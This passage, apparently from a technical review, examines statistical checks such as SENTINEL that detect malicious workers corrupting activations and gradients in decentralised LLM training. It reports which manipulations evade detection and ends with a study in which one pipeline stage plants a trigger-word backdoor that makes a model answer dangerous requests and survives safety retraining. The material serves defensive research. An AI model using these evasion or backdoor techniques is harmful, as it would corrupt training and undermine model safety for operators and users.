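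The trainer nodes also replace tainted gradients with zeros, which the team found made training more stable. This is probably because a stage that receives zero gradients computes parameter gradients of zero even if its input is false, so the tainted microbatch drops out of the update. Random routing also means that no group of workers depends on one affected row.

### When one missed worker contaminates every average

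Separate averages work only if the trainer nodes agree on what is normal. Otherwise a worker could pass one trainer node's check and fail another's with the same signal. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that the spread of the 32 activation averages shrank during training. The spread of the gradient averages grew but stayed around 10⁻⁷, which is weak evidence of agreement by itself because activation gradients are also tiny. Stronger evidence comes from one worker at layer 12, for which the trainer nodes' limits developed in similar ways. The worker began its attack around step 2,150, and the trainer nodes flagged and banned it.

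The running averages stay useful only as long as the checks catch most attackers. In the fixed grid, one replica's signal has a weight of 0.1/8, or 1.25%, in the running average. A trainer node updates its average from a single signal, so a false activation that it fails to catch has a weight of 10%, eight times as much.

Random routing lets a single undetected malicious worker shift all 32 averages. Honest signals then lie farther from the averages, and some cross the limits and are flagged. Flagged signals do not enter the averages, so the false signals make up a larger share of them. This can pull the averages farther in the wrong direction until every honest worker at the stage is flagged.

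The rule for when more than half of a stage's workers are flagged would not easily prevent this. The published outline of the SWARM version omits the rule, and a trainer node cannot apply it in the same form because it never sees all of a stage's workers at once. The team concludes that the limits need especially careful calibration in SWARM parallelism.

### Cheap alarms that trigger recomputation

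Researchers who work on faulty hardware have developed similar checks, but most of these use the statistics only to flag suspicious steps, which the system then repeats. The system can therefore check everything with little compute and a small part exactly, without removing honest workers because of a false alarm.

Altenbernd and colleagues record how training behaves during a warm-up, then watch for sudden jumps in the size of the gradient and of the optimizer's updates. When they find one, they recompute the latest step. With recomputation, the final loss at all three model sizes stayed close to that of fault-free runs. They did not inject further faults while repeating a step, so recovery may have been easier than it would be on a chip that keeps failing.

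Lei, Zheng and colleagues also divide the task into two stages, a sensor and a verifier, in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026). Their system, AEGIS, checks for faulty chips while large models train at ByteDance.

The check by Xia and colleagues is the most similar to SENTINEL. In a language model, each block of a layer adds its output to the signal passing through. The check measures how much this addition changes the signal's typical size and compares the change on each GPU with the median of the other GPUs. The comparison works even though the GPUs process different texts, because they hold the same weights. As in SENTINEL, the limits depend on recent history, here 64 steps. The check leaves each step's largest deviation out of that history, so an undetected error is less likely to widen the limits. The most abnormal GPU must also stand out clearly from the second most abnormal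 one, so a shift that affects all GPUs does not trigger an alarm.

In 1,628 steps without faults, this check raised one false alarm. Its detection rate depended heavily on the size of the error:

| Model | Errors in 10 numbers | Errors in 100,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 35% | 85% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 15% | 67% |

A check that misses small errors is adequate if only large ones matter. Xia and colleagues do not rely on that assumption for the queries and keys, where errors barely show in later signals but still do lasting damage. Their system computes the queries and keys twice at every step and compares the results. The full system, which also rescales gradients to make bit flips less harmful, added between 1.7% and 6.8% to the training time. A SENTINEL verifier could not repeat the computation in this way, because it receives only a stage's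 outputs and does not have the weights.

### Checks in split learning

In split learning, a client holds private data and some of a model's layers, and a server holds the remaining layers. They exchange activations and activation gradients, as in a short pipeline. The usual threat is a server that sends forged gradients to make the client's layers reveal the private data, so here the client does the checking.

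An early defence called SplitGuard had the client mix in fake samples as a trap. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a malicious server can use its own model to recognize these samples and answer them deceptively. Later defences, including SplitOut, only examine the returned gradients. SplitOut builds a reference from clean gradients and tests whether each new one lies in an unusually sparse region, far from its neighbours. According to the survey, it can stop an attack early.

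*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) warns that wrongly accusing honest participants can itself disrupt training, which is a reason to require many outliers before such a scheme raises an alarm. However, a high threshold leaves room for persistent small changes. In an experiment in *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (2025), the server altered its gradients to plant a hidden watermark in the client's part of the model. A check modelled on SplitOut was set to raise an alarm at more than 128 anomalous gradients in a window of 256, but the watermarked run peaked at about 40 in a round.

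## What happened to the same runs with and without checks

A verifier's limits must be tight enough to stop malicious workers and loose enough to spare honest ones. To test whether SENTINEL manages both, Dolatabadi and colleagues repeatedly trained the same small model, varying what the malicious workers sent and whether verifiers checked it. The runs covered more than 75 attack set-ups.

### The set-up

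The standard run trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for 5,000 steps on the grid of 16 stages and eight replicas. The training text came from C4, FineWeb or OpenWebText, which are collections of web pages. A few servers, each with eight data-centre GPUs, simulated all 128 workers, which in a real network would belong to strangers.

Every worker was honest for the first 1,000 steps while the verifiers built up their running averages. After that, two of the eight replicas at each attacked stage were malicious. The reported detection rates imply 24 malicious workers in all. Six started attacking at the same time, and the others started in later rounds, some as late as step 4,411. All malicious workers in a run used the same manipulation.

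The team ran each attack with and without verifiers and measured the final loss on passages kept out of the training data. It also recorded recall (the share of malicious workers that the verifiers flagged) and the average number of steps between a worker's first false signal and its ban.

Loss differences of about 0.02 mean little in these experiments, because gaps that size can appear without any attack. On C4, attack-free runs ended at a loss of 3.821 without verifiers and 3.819 with them, but on FineWeb they ended at 3.840 and 3.818. Most of the results also come from a single run each. The team repeated two of the attacks with five random seeds. With verifiers, the loss was 3.843 ± 0.008 when workers sent old activations and 3.832 ± 0.004 when they sent disguised noise.

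### Loss and detection for each manipulation

The table gives the results on C4 for 15 of the 24 manipulations. "Disguised noise" is noise the team designed to be hard to notice, and the percentages in brackets are the team's settings.

| What the malicious workers sent | Loss without checks | Loss with checks | Recall | Steps to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False activations** | | | | |
| Zeros | 11.761 | 3.809 | 100% | 6.5 |
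| Ones | 7.778 | 3.817 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Random values | 7.778 | 3.827 | 100% | 6.5 |
| Disguised noise (99%) | 7.682 | 3.826 | 100% | 6.5 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.675 | 3.841 | 100% | 13.2 |
| Random sign changes (30%) | 4.567 | 3.841 | 100% | 70.9 |
| All signs reversed | 4.109 | 3.824 | 100% | 6.4 |
| An added offset | 3.892 | 3.830 | 91.7% | 14.6 |
| **False activation gradients** | | | | |
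| An added offset | 10.813 | 3.828 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Ones | 10.630 | 3.816 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 10.157 | 3.826 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Disguised noise (99%) | 4.176 | 3.943 | 79.2% | 211 |
| Random sign changes (1%) | 3.982 | 3.990 | 0% | none |
| Zeros | 3.942 | 3.829 | 100% | 6.4 |
| All signs reversed | 3.893 | 3.893 | 0% | none |

With checks, every run with false activations ended between 3.809 and 3.841, about where the unattacked runs ended. This includes the run attacked with zeros, which ended at 11.76 without checks.

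Most bans came after six or seven steps. Since a worker is banned only after five violations, the verifiers must have flagged these workers at almost every step. A value of 1.0 means the false gradients were so extreme that the verifiers banned the worker at once. The random sign changes (30%) led to a ban only after 71 steps, because many of those signals stayed inside the limits. The delay did little harm, probably because the verifiers replace tainted gradients from the first flag onwards.

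False gradients were harder to catch. The verifiers missed every worker that reversed the signs of its gradients and, on C4, every worker that changed signs at random, at all three settings. The checks made no difference to these four runs, which ended with losses between 3.89 and 3.99 either way. Those losses are at most 0.17 above the unattacked run, which is about 18% higher perplexity.

### What the levels of 11.76 and 7.7 mean

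Sending zeros forward gave a final loss of 11.761 on all three datasets, which is the loss of uniform guessing. A loss near 7.7 is probably that of a model that predicts tokens only from how often each one occurs.

The lowest loss such a model can reach is the entropy of the token frequencies, −Σ p ln p, where p is each token's share of the text. *TokEval* (2026), a set of measures for comparing vocabularies, calls this quantity unigram entropy.

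This interpretation is an inference, but a rough calculation is consistent with it. Word frequencies approximately follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the *k*-th most common item is proportional to 1/*k*. For 128,000 tokens, that gives an entropy of 8.1 nats. If the frequencies fall slightly faster, as 1/*k*<sup>1.05</sup>, the entropy is 7.5 nats. The observed level lies between the two, but the calculation is too sensitive to the exponent to confirm the interpretation.

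The pattern across the datasets is better evidence:

| False activations, no checks | C4 | FineWeb | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.761 | 11.761 | 11.761 |
| Ones | 7.778 | 7.793 | 7.820 |
| Random values | 7.778 | 7.793 | 7.821 |

Ones and random values are very different attacks, yet their final losses were within 0.001 of each other on each dataset and changed slightly from one dataset to the next. A model that knows only token frequencies would show this pattern, because its loss depends on the text and not on the false values. Counting the tokens in C4 and computing the entropy of their distribution would test this directly. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) estimates token frequencies by counting, but on a different collection of text.

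In effect, the attacks sent the model back to a state that models normally pass through early in training. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four language models of different designs and found that all of them first predicted tokens by frequency alone, then began to use the neighbouring token, and only later the wider context. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) reports the same sequence.

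The honest last stages can learn weights that turn a vector of ones into the right token frequencies, but with a vector of zeros they can only give every token the same probability. Both vectors contain equally little information about the text.

The runs with old activations and disguised noise ended about 0.1 lower, between 7.67 and 7.71. In those runs, a little information about the text may still have reached the last stages.

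A quarter of the replicas at each stage could reduce the whole model to this level because, with two malicious replicas out of eight at each of 12 stages, the chance that a row contains no attacker is only (6/8)¹², or about 3%. If all 24 attackers kept attacking once they had started, most likely none of the eight rows stayed clean.

### Why the same numbers do different harm forward and backward

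Seven of the 12 kinds of false activation drove the loss on C4 above 7, but only four of the 12 kinds of false gradient did. With those four, the loss ended at 9.6 to 10.8, higher than with most of the activation attacks. On OpenWebText, gradients from 100 steps earlier raised the loss to 11.5, close to the loss from uniform guessing.

The difference in reach described earlier explains why more activation attacks than gradient attacks were harmful. A false activation deprives the later stages of information about the text, so the last stages learn to predict from token frequencies alone. This roughly limits the damage, except when the false activations are zeros.

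A false activation gradient pushes the weights of earlier stages in a wrong direction but leaves the forward pass intact. Its effect depends on whether it is large enough to dominate the average over eight replicas, and a gradient of all ones is. The earlier stages then change at every step in a direction unrelated to the text. The loss can rise above that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone, probably because the activations reaching the last stages keep changing faster than those stages can adjust.

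The effect of the added offset depended strongly on size. It raised the loss to only 3.89 when added to activations, but to 10.81 when added to gradients.

By contrast, reversing the signs of the gradients was nearly harmless. If two of eight replicas send back the negative of the true gradient, the average at the stage that receives these gradients is (6 − 2)/8, or half its normal size. Its direction is still correct, and AdamW rescales the step, so the attack has little effect on that stage.

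### Honest workers flagged by mistake

Precision, the share of flagged workers that were malicious, was 100% in most of the C4 runs. It was 88.9% when workers sent old activations, which corresponds to three honest workers flagged along with the 24 malicious ones. When workers added the offset to activations, the verifiers flagged 22 malicious workers and four honest ones.

Some runs on the other datasets went worse. On FineWeb, random sign changes in the activations (10%) led to a precision of 51.1%. The verifiers flagged all 24 attackers, and the precision implies that they also flagged 23 honest workers, more than a fifth of the honest workers in the grid. This hardly hurt the model, which had a final loss of 3.829. Flagging an honest worker wastes computation but puts no false numbers into the update.

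Verification was least successful against random sign changes in gradients on OpenWebText. At the 1% setting, the verifiers caught four of the 24 attackers, after 1,516 steps on average, and flagged 29 honest workers. The final loss was 3.990, compared with 3.957 without verification, so using verifiers would have left the honest operators worse off in that run.

### Checks that prevent little

A weak check can fail even when it finds all the attackers. Dolatabadi and colleagues showed this by changing parts of SENTINEL. They first replaced its running average with the plain average of the current step's activations and had the malicious workers send activations from earlier steps.

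| Reference for measuring distance | Precision | Recall | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only (β = 0) | 23.1% | 100% | 6.248 |
| Running average, β = 0.6 | 94.7% | 100% | 3.894 |
| Running average, β = 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients | 100% | 100% | 3.826 |
| Running average, β = 0.99 | 90.0% | 100% | 3.875 |

The average of a single step is a poor reference because it represents only eight sets of passages, so it fluctuates widely from step to step, and because it includes the false activations that the verifier is trying to judge. With this reference, the verifiers flagged more than three honest workers for each malicious one. The run's final loss was far above normal, probably because so many flags made the verifiers replace most of the real gradients with averages. The exact value of β mattered much less, as long as the average covered more than one step.

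The team then let the verifiers use only one of the four distance measures at a time. In this test, three of the eight workers in each stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks on both activations and gradients.

| Distance measure | Precision | Recall | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized Euclidean distance | 75.0% | 75.0% | 10.274 |
| Sign flip ratio | 42.9% | 83.3% | 8.882 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 40.0% | 94.4% | 6.332 |
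| Mean absolute difference | 71.1% | 88.9% | 3.883 |
| All four | 83.7% | 92.3% | 3.831 |

The normalized Euclidean distance had the second-best F1 score of the four single measures but the worst loss. This is probably because it subtracts the mean from each signal before comparing, so it can't detect a constant offset added to every entry. Adding an offset to the gradients was the most destructive gradient attack in the main experiment, producing a loss of 10.81 in the unverified run. A run can still fail when the verifier misses only a quarter of the attackers, if that quarter includes the most destructive ones.

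The mean absolute difference responds directly to size and came close to the full method on its own. The gap of 0.05 is larger than the variation between seeds, so the other three measures also contribute. A system that had to save computation could reasonably start with the mean absolute difference.

These two tables also show that recall and F1 don't reliably predict how a run turns out. The sliced Wasserstein distance detected 94.4% of the attackers, more than the full method did, but the loss still rose to 6.3.

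### Mixed attacks and an attacker who knows the method

Saboteurs in a real network would not all choose the same attack, so the mixed test randomly assigned each malicious worker a target (activations or gradients) and a manipulation. Three of the eight replicas at each attacked stage were malicious, and all of them began attacking at the same time.

| Text | Precision | Recall | Steps to a ban | Loss, attacked with checks | Loss, not attacked |
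|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 78 | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| FineWeb | 81.8% | 92.3% | 66 | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| OpenWebText | 91.9% | 87.2% | 53 | 3.784 | 3.778 |

With checks, all three attacked runs ended within 0.013 of the unattacked ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On C4, the checks flagged 36 of the 39 malicious workers and seven honest ones, so the network lost about a third of its 128 workers.

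Bans took much longer on average here than in the main experiment. A few slow cases could explain this, because the mixture included both crude attacks that lead to a ban within a few steps and subtle ones that take hundreds.

Another test used an attacker that knows how SENTINEL works. It keeps its own running average with the same β as the verifiers and sends values close to a slightly outdated version of that average. Each time, it pushes the values a little towards a fixed target to steer the model, and adds some noise so that they look statistically ordinary.

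Without checks, the attack worked on both activations and gradients. The loss ended at 7.776 and 7.777, almost the same as with ones and random values on the same text. The gradient result suggests that ruined early stages can cut off information about the text as thoroughly as false activations can.

With checks, the verifiers flagged every attacker and no honest worker, and the losses were 3.835 and 3.818. Dolatabadi and colleagues explain that the attacker can average only its own signals, which make up a small part of what the verifier averages. Another reason is probably that SENTINEL also flags signals that are too close to the average.

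The test does not show how well the method by Dolatabadi and colleagues would work against the most capable attackers, and they acknowledge that it may not generalize to every strategy. The attacker in this test imitates the average itself instead of aiming for the distance from it at which honest signals usually lie. The provider in the tests by Su and colleagues was harder to stop because it knew the permitted tolerance and stayed just inside it.

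### Larger grids and models, other designs and longer runs

Doubling the number of replicas to 16 increased the grid to 256 workers, with six malicious workers out of 16 at each attacked stage. The verifiers caught every worker that sent random values, old values or disguised noise forward, and nearly every worker that falsified gradients. They caught only 25.6% of the workers that added an offset to their activations, and that run had the highest final loss of the eight, 3.981 compared with 3.890 for the lowest. Each step processed twice as many passages as in the smaller grid, but the loss was higher under every attack except disguised noise in the gradients. The team did little tuning for this configuration, which may explain part of the difference.

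In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 64 workers, the verifiers found every malicious worker that sent old activations, but precision was 37.5%. There were three malicious workers for every five honest ones, so the verifiers seem to have flagged everyone at the attacked stages. The loss rose only from 3.723 to 3.774, but a public run would have had to turn away every volunteer at those stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs improvement in this case. On the same model, recall was zero against offsets in both activations and gradients, with losses of 3.738 and 3.805.

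The team also tested two mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains several subnetworks and sends each token through only some of them. It kept the detection settings it had chosen for the ordinary 0.6-billion-parameter model. The largest test used a Llama 3 model with 4 billion parameters on 176 workers. In these three runs, the attackers falsified only activations.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Loss, attacked with checks | Loss, not attacked |
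|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 type, 0.4 billion (mixture of experts) | 73.5% | 92.3% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3 type, 1 billion (mixture of experts) | 94.6% | 97.2% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Llama 3, 4 billion | 94.9% | 68.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

The settings also worked well for the mixture-of-experts models. In the 4-billion-parameter run, the verifiers missed almost a third of the attackers, and the final loss was 0.046 higher than in the unattacked run, which is about 5% higher perplexity.

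This is weak evidence about training at a useful scale, because the 4-billion-parameter model saw only about half a billion tokens. That is roughly one token for every eight weights, while a common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per weight. Its loss of 3.67 is barely better than the 3.84 that the model one seventh its size reached on the same text. The run tests the checks on larger signals and more stages, but it provides little evidence about the later phase of training, when progress is slow and a small persistent disturbance might matter more.

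To see what happened later in training, the team trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 0.25-billion-parameter GPT-2-type model for 30,000 steps, six times the usual length. Half of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious, but only one of them attacked in each round, so the test was milder than if all of them had attacked at once.

| Model and text | Precision | Recall | Loss, attacked with checks | Loss, not attacked |
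|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, C4 | 76.0% | 86.4% | 3.357 | 3.347 |
| Llama 3, FineWeb | 88.6% | 88.6% | 3.465 | 3.459 |
| Llama 3, OpenWebText | 78.0% | 88.6% | 3.316 | 3.313 |
| GPT-2 type, C4 | 91.2% | 86.1% | 3.747 | 3.650 |
| GPT-2 type, FineWeb | 91.2% | 86.1% | 3.752 | 3.731 |
| GPT-2 type, OpenWebText | 73.3% | 91.7% | 3.571 | 3.531 |

The Llama 3 runs stayed within 0.01 of their unattacked counterparts. The GPT-2-type model had a gap of almost 0.1 on C4, although its detection scores there were better than the Llama 3 model's. Each setting was run only once, so it is hard to say whether the attacks or chance caused that gap.

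The verifiers banned half of the detected attackers in each of the six runs within five steps, the minimum for an ordinary ban. The average time to a ban ranged from 44 to 320 steps, so some attackers stayed much longer.

### The run on 128 separate machines

These experiments all used a fixed grid inside a few servers. To test conditions closer to an open network, Dolatabadi and colleagues moved the 0.6-billion-parameter model to SWARM parallelism and rented 128 cloud machines, one for each worker, which the cloud provider could withdraw at any time. Most of these machines had a T4 GPU. They had no direct connections to each other, and 32 trainer nodes on four CPU machines relayed and checked the signals.

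The workers compressed their signals 25-fold, so the team first tested the checks on compressed signals in the fixed grid. The verifiers caught all the attackers in 10 of the 12 single-attack runs. In the other two, they caught 75% of the attackers that added a constant offset to their activations and none of those that added a random offset. The random-offset run had the highest loss of the 12, at 4.325, while the others ended between 4.247 and 4.300. In a mixed attack, the verifiers caught 88.9% of the attackers and the loss was 4.278. These losses are not comparable with the earlier ones because the model, text and batch size differed.

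On the cloud machines, three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and the team ran two scenarios.

| Attacks in the SWARM run | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False gradients only, attackers independent | 100% | 75.0% | 85.7% |
| False gradients and activations, 15% of attackers starting together | 100% | 66.7% | 80.0% |

The attacks disrupted training in the runs without checks, but with checks the loss kept falling in both scenarios. Up to a third of the attackers still went undetected, which Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute to attacks that were too weak to disturb training.

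The trainer nodes flagged no honest worker in either scenario, so the attackers they missed did not cause them to flag a whole stage. But because renting 128 machines is expensive, the team stopped at 2,500 steps and fitted all the attacks into that time. Slow contamination of the averages would have had little chance to develop.

The SWARM run is the most realistic test of SENTINEL, but the same team designed the attacks, the defence and its settings, and operated every machine. No other group appears to have published a replication. Pluralis Research trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs in a public run. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes that run's safeguard as a weak check on the integrity of the workers' code and says verification of each stage is still to come.

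## Whether manipulation that escapes detection is harmless

In the SWARM run, the trainer nodes missed up to a third of the attackers, but the loss kept falling. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude from results like this one that a worker whose false signals pass the checks can do little harm to training. If they are right, a verifier doesn't need to catch every attacker, and full recomputation uses far more compute than its benefits justify. They support the claim with a pattern across their experiments and a convergence theorem.

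### The worst attacks were the easiest to catch

The main experiments with the 0.6-billion-parameter model cover 24 manipulations on three datasets, or 72 attacked set-ups. The table groups these set-ups by how much damage the manipulation did without checks. With checks on, the largest gap between an attacked run and the unattacked run on the same text is in the last column.

| Final loss without checks | Set-ups | Recall | Largest remaining gap with checks |
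|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7 | 33 | 100% in every run | 0.02 |
| 4.01 to 4.72 | 21 | 75% to 100% | 0.15 |
| Below 4.01 | 18 | 0% to 100% | 0.22 |

The first row is the best evidence for the claim. In all 33 set-ups that ruined an unprotected model, the verifiers caught every attacker, and the final loss was almost the same as it would have been without an attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues plot more than 75 set-ups and show the same relationship: the attacks that caused the highest losses also had the highest F1 scores.

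The pattern fits the main argument for statistical checks, that a manipulation large enough to ruin a run also stands out.

The last row of the table complicates this. After the verifiers removed the most destructive attacks, the most harmful ones left were sign changes in gradients, which had looked mild in runs without verifiers. A saboteur who knows that a run has verifiers would choose among the attacks that pass. The table gives little evidence about the worst of those, because the team chose most of its attacks without trying to evade the checks.

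### From a detection limit to a limit on the damage

The theorem is meant to cover attacks nobody has tried yet. It assumes a simplified verifier that flags a signal if its distance from the running average differs from a reference value by more than a fixed limit τ.

1. **How large a change passes.** Let K be the most that the measured distance can change per unit of change in the signal or in the running average. A worker that shifts its signal by ε moves the distance by at most K × ε. If a share γ of the replicas do this, they also shift the running average by at most γ × ε, which adds at most K × γ × ε. The verifier therefore flags none of them as long as ε ≤ τ / (K × (1 + γ)).
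2. **How much the gradient changes.** The amplification bound described earlier turns this ε into a maximum error in the stage's averaged parameter gradient, ζ = γ × G × ε.
3. **Where training ends.** If no gradient is off by more than ζ, the true gradient becomes small on average, down to a floor that depends on ζ.

Suppose one of the eight replicas of stage 2 in the three-weight model is malicious, and the verifier allows a deviation of τ = 0.2. The distance is the absolute difference from the running average, so K is 1. G is also 1. The worker can shift its activation by 0.2/1.125, or about 0.18. This changes the average gradient of b by at most 0.18/8, or about 0.02, compared with an honest gradient of −1. With three malicious replicas, each can shift its activation by only 0.15, but the gradient error rises to 0.05.

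The formal result for the third step is

average of ‖∇L‖² over T steps ≤ (L₀ − L\*) / (α × T) + (C × ζ² + D × σ²) / α.

Here ‖∇L‖ is the length of the true gradient, L₀ is the initial loss, L\* is a lower bound on the loss, and σ² is the variance in honest gradients caused by batches containing different passages. The constants α, C and D depend on the step size, the momentum and the curvature of the loss.

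The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second doesn't depend on T, so it remains. A smaller step size reduces the σ² part of the second term but doesn't remove the ζ² part. In the simplest case, gradient descent without momentum and with very small steps, the floor is at best about ζ². In the example with one malicious replica, training could stall once the norm of the true gradient falls to about 0.02, because an error of that size can cancel it.

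Dolatabadi and colleagues check that the formula gives the standard result for gradient descent when ζ is zero. They note that a lower τ reduces the possible damage but causes more honest workers to be flagged. They leave separate limits for each stage to future work and say that they did not aim for the tightest possible bounds.

### A small gradient does not mean a good model

The theorem limits the average length of the gradient, so a run can satisfy it and still end at a bad stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is high. In the three-weight model, if a, b and c are all 0, every gradient is zero because each one contains the product of the other two weights. The prediction is then 0 and the loss is 2, four times the loss at the start.

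According to the paper's informal summary, undetected workers can move the final solution away from the optimum only by an amount proportional to τ. This goes further than the proof, since the formal theorem doesn't cover the distance from the optimum or the final loss. It also doesn't cover the model's behavior on particular inputs.

### Signals that pass can differ greatly from honest ones

The first step also has a gap. It shows that the verifier will accept any sufficiently small change, but the conclusion requires that any change the verifier accepts is small, and this doesn't follow.

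Suppose the running average is 1 and honest activations usually lie about 0.25 away from it. A worker whose correct result is 1.25 sends 0.75 instead. The sent value is still 0.25 from the average, so the verifier does not flag it. The signal has changed by 0.5, although according to the formula, undetected changes in this example should not exceed 0.18.

In the experiments, the verifiers caught no worker that reversed all the signs of its activation gradient, on any of the three datasets, even though this changes the gradient by twice its own length. This is probably because activation gradients for different texts point in different directions, so their running average is close to zero. A gradient and its negative are then about equally far from the average by all four distance measures. Activations have a more stable average, which would explain why the verifiers caught reversed activations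 within about six steps.

Even the changes that the formula allows can be large in one place, because it limits only their total length. For a signal of 12.6 million entries with a typical size of 1, a permitted mean absolute difference of 0.15, and two malicious replicas out of eight, the formula allows a change with a length of about 430. Spread evenly over all the entries, that is about 0.12 each. But the 1,024 activations that represent a single token have a length of only about 32, so a change concentrated on one token could be 13 times as large as the token's activations.

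The damage from such a change depends on the amplification factor G, which the team did not measure. Without G, nobody can calculate a value for ζ, so the theorem is compatible with both a negligible effect and a ruinous one.

### The theorem describes a different training run

Three of the theorem's assumptions do not match the experiments.

The proof is for gradient descent with momentum, but the team trained with AdamW, which can amplify small errors.

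The proof also keeps τ fixed, but SENTINEL's limits adapt to recent unflagged signals, including those of an undetected attacker. So the theorem does not cover an attacker who starts with small deviations and slowly increases them as the limits adapt.

Finally, the proof requires distance measures that change gradually, but the sign flip ratio can change abruptly, since moving an entry from 0.0001 to −0.0001 counts as a full flip. This mismatch matters less than the others because it makes the verifier more sensitive to some tiny changes than the proof assumes.

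The theorem therefore explains why stricter limits should reduce the damage, but only the measurements can show whether the damage in these runs was small.

### What undetected workers cost

The clearest measurements are of sign changes in activation gradients, which the verifiers almost never caught. The second column gives the length of the change relative to the honest gradient, calculated from the share of signs the worker flips. The other columns give the final loss with checks.

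| Signs flipped | Relative size of the change | C4 | FineWeb | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 0 | 3.819 | 3.818 | 3.773 |
| All | 2.0 | 3.893 | 3.888 | 3.847 |
| 30%, at random | 1.1 | 3.944 | 3.941 | 3.901 |
| 10%, at random | 0.6 | 3.982 | 3.990 | 3.967 |
| 1%, at random | 0.2 | 3.990 | 3.989 | 3.990 |

On C4, flipping 1% of the signs raised perplexity by about 19%, from 46 to 54, and the checks made no real difference. On OpenWebText, loss was 0.217 higher, which corresponds to 24% higher perplexity.

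These gaps are more than 20 times the variation between random seeds that the team measured in two other set-ups, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. They are also tiny compared with the collapse to losses of 7.7 or 11.76 in the unprotected runs. Dolatabadi and colleagues call the impact of such attacks limited, which is fair if the aim is to keep a run from collapsing, but harder to accept for people who pay for the computation. The unattacked model's loss on C4 fell from about 3.82 after 5,000 steps to 3.35 in a run of 30,000. If the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, an unattacked run would reach 3.99 after about 2,600 steps. By this rough estimate, the undetected workers set the run back by nearly half of its training.

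On all three datasets, the attacks also rank in almost exactly the opposite order from the one the theorem suggests. If damage depended on the size of the change, reversing all the signs should have been the worst attack and flipping 1% the mildest. Simple averaging predicts the same order as the theorem. If two of eight replicas flip 1% of their signs at random, the average gradient should keep 99.5% of its normal size, compared with 50% if they reverse all of them.

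The paper does not explain this. The percentages may not mean what the paper's description of the attack suggests, but reversing every sign is the largest of the four changes under any reading. It did the least harm, so the size of a manipulation was a poor guide to its effect here.

Other undetected manipulations did less damage. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the offsets that the verifiers missed raised the loss by 0.082 (about 9% higher perplexity) when applied to activation gradients and by 0.015 when applied to activations. The team reports no unprotected runs for this model, so it isn't clear whether the offsets were weak or the verifiers limited the damage by flagging signals, even though they never banned anyone.

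### Whether longer training would close the gap

If attackers only slow a run down, it could make up the lost progress by training longer. The theorem doesn't rule out lasting damage, because its ζ² term doesn't shrink with additional steps. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, and a run may do much better.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove lower limits for a related case. They study data-parallel training in which a server combines the workers' parameter gradients with a robust rule. Malicious workers can then keep the average squared gradient above a floor, however long training continues. The floor has two parts:

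- One part is proportional to κ × σ², where σ² is again the noise in honest gradients and κ measures how far the rule's result can stray from the honest average. Even the best rule has a κ of at least 0.5 with two malicious workers out of eight, and 1.5 with three.
- The other part is proportional to κ and to how much the honest workers' data differ from each other. It disappears if all workers draw their passages at random from the same data.

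Worker momentum, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, removes the first part but not the second. So if the honest workers share the same data and the replicas use both a robust rule and worker momentum, longer training can in principle overcome the attackers.

The SENTINEL experiments with sign changes used neither. They also differ from the case Ruan and colleagues analyse, because a false activation gradient corrupts the parameter gradients of honest workers at earlier stages. Their result gives reason to doubt that more steps alone would close the gaps, but it doesn't prove that the gaps would persist under AdamW.

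Most of the 30,000-step runs ended within 0.04 of the unattacked runs, but this does not settle whether undetected manipulation is harmless, because the runs used a random mixture of attacks and the verifiers banned most of the attackers. A direct test, which the team did not run, would let a quarter of the replicas flip 1% of their gradient signs for 30,000 steps and compare the gap with the one at 5,000 steps.

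### A backdoor that the loss did not reveal

Everything so far concerns the loss. For an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor, a normal loss is part of the plan.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested this in a pipeline. They took Llama 3.2 Instruct, a finished model with one billion parameters, and post-trained it (trained it further) on conversations about finance. They split the model into four stages of four layers, with a single worker holding each stage. The attacker held the second stage and saw neither the text nor the model's replies. Nobody checked the signals between stages.

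The attack was meant to make the model comply with dangerous requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. The outcomes were as follows:

- The validation loss was almost the same as in a run without an attack, and the model learned the finance task normally.
- With the trigger word, the model answered 94% of the dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions on making malware. A separate model trained to recognize unsafe replies did the judging.
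- Without the trigger word, it behaved much like the unattacked model, which answered about 20% of these requests because the finance training had weakened its safety behaviour.

The team tested only one defence, a further round of safety training on the finished model with examples of appropriate replies to dangerous requests. Afterwards the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of such requests. A cruder version of the attack caused a visible spike in the loss at the start, and the safety training removed its backdoor.

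The study covers one small model, one training dataset and one position in the pipeline. The attacker also needs to know the starting model and which layers it holds, though participants in an open run would usually know the starting model and could often work out the layers. Still, the experiment shows that controlling one middle stage can be enough for the attack to work, and that a person watching only the loss may see nothing wrong.

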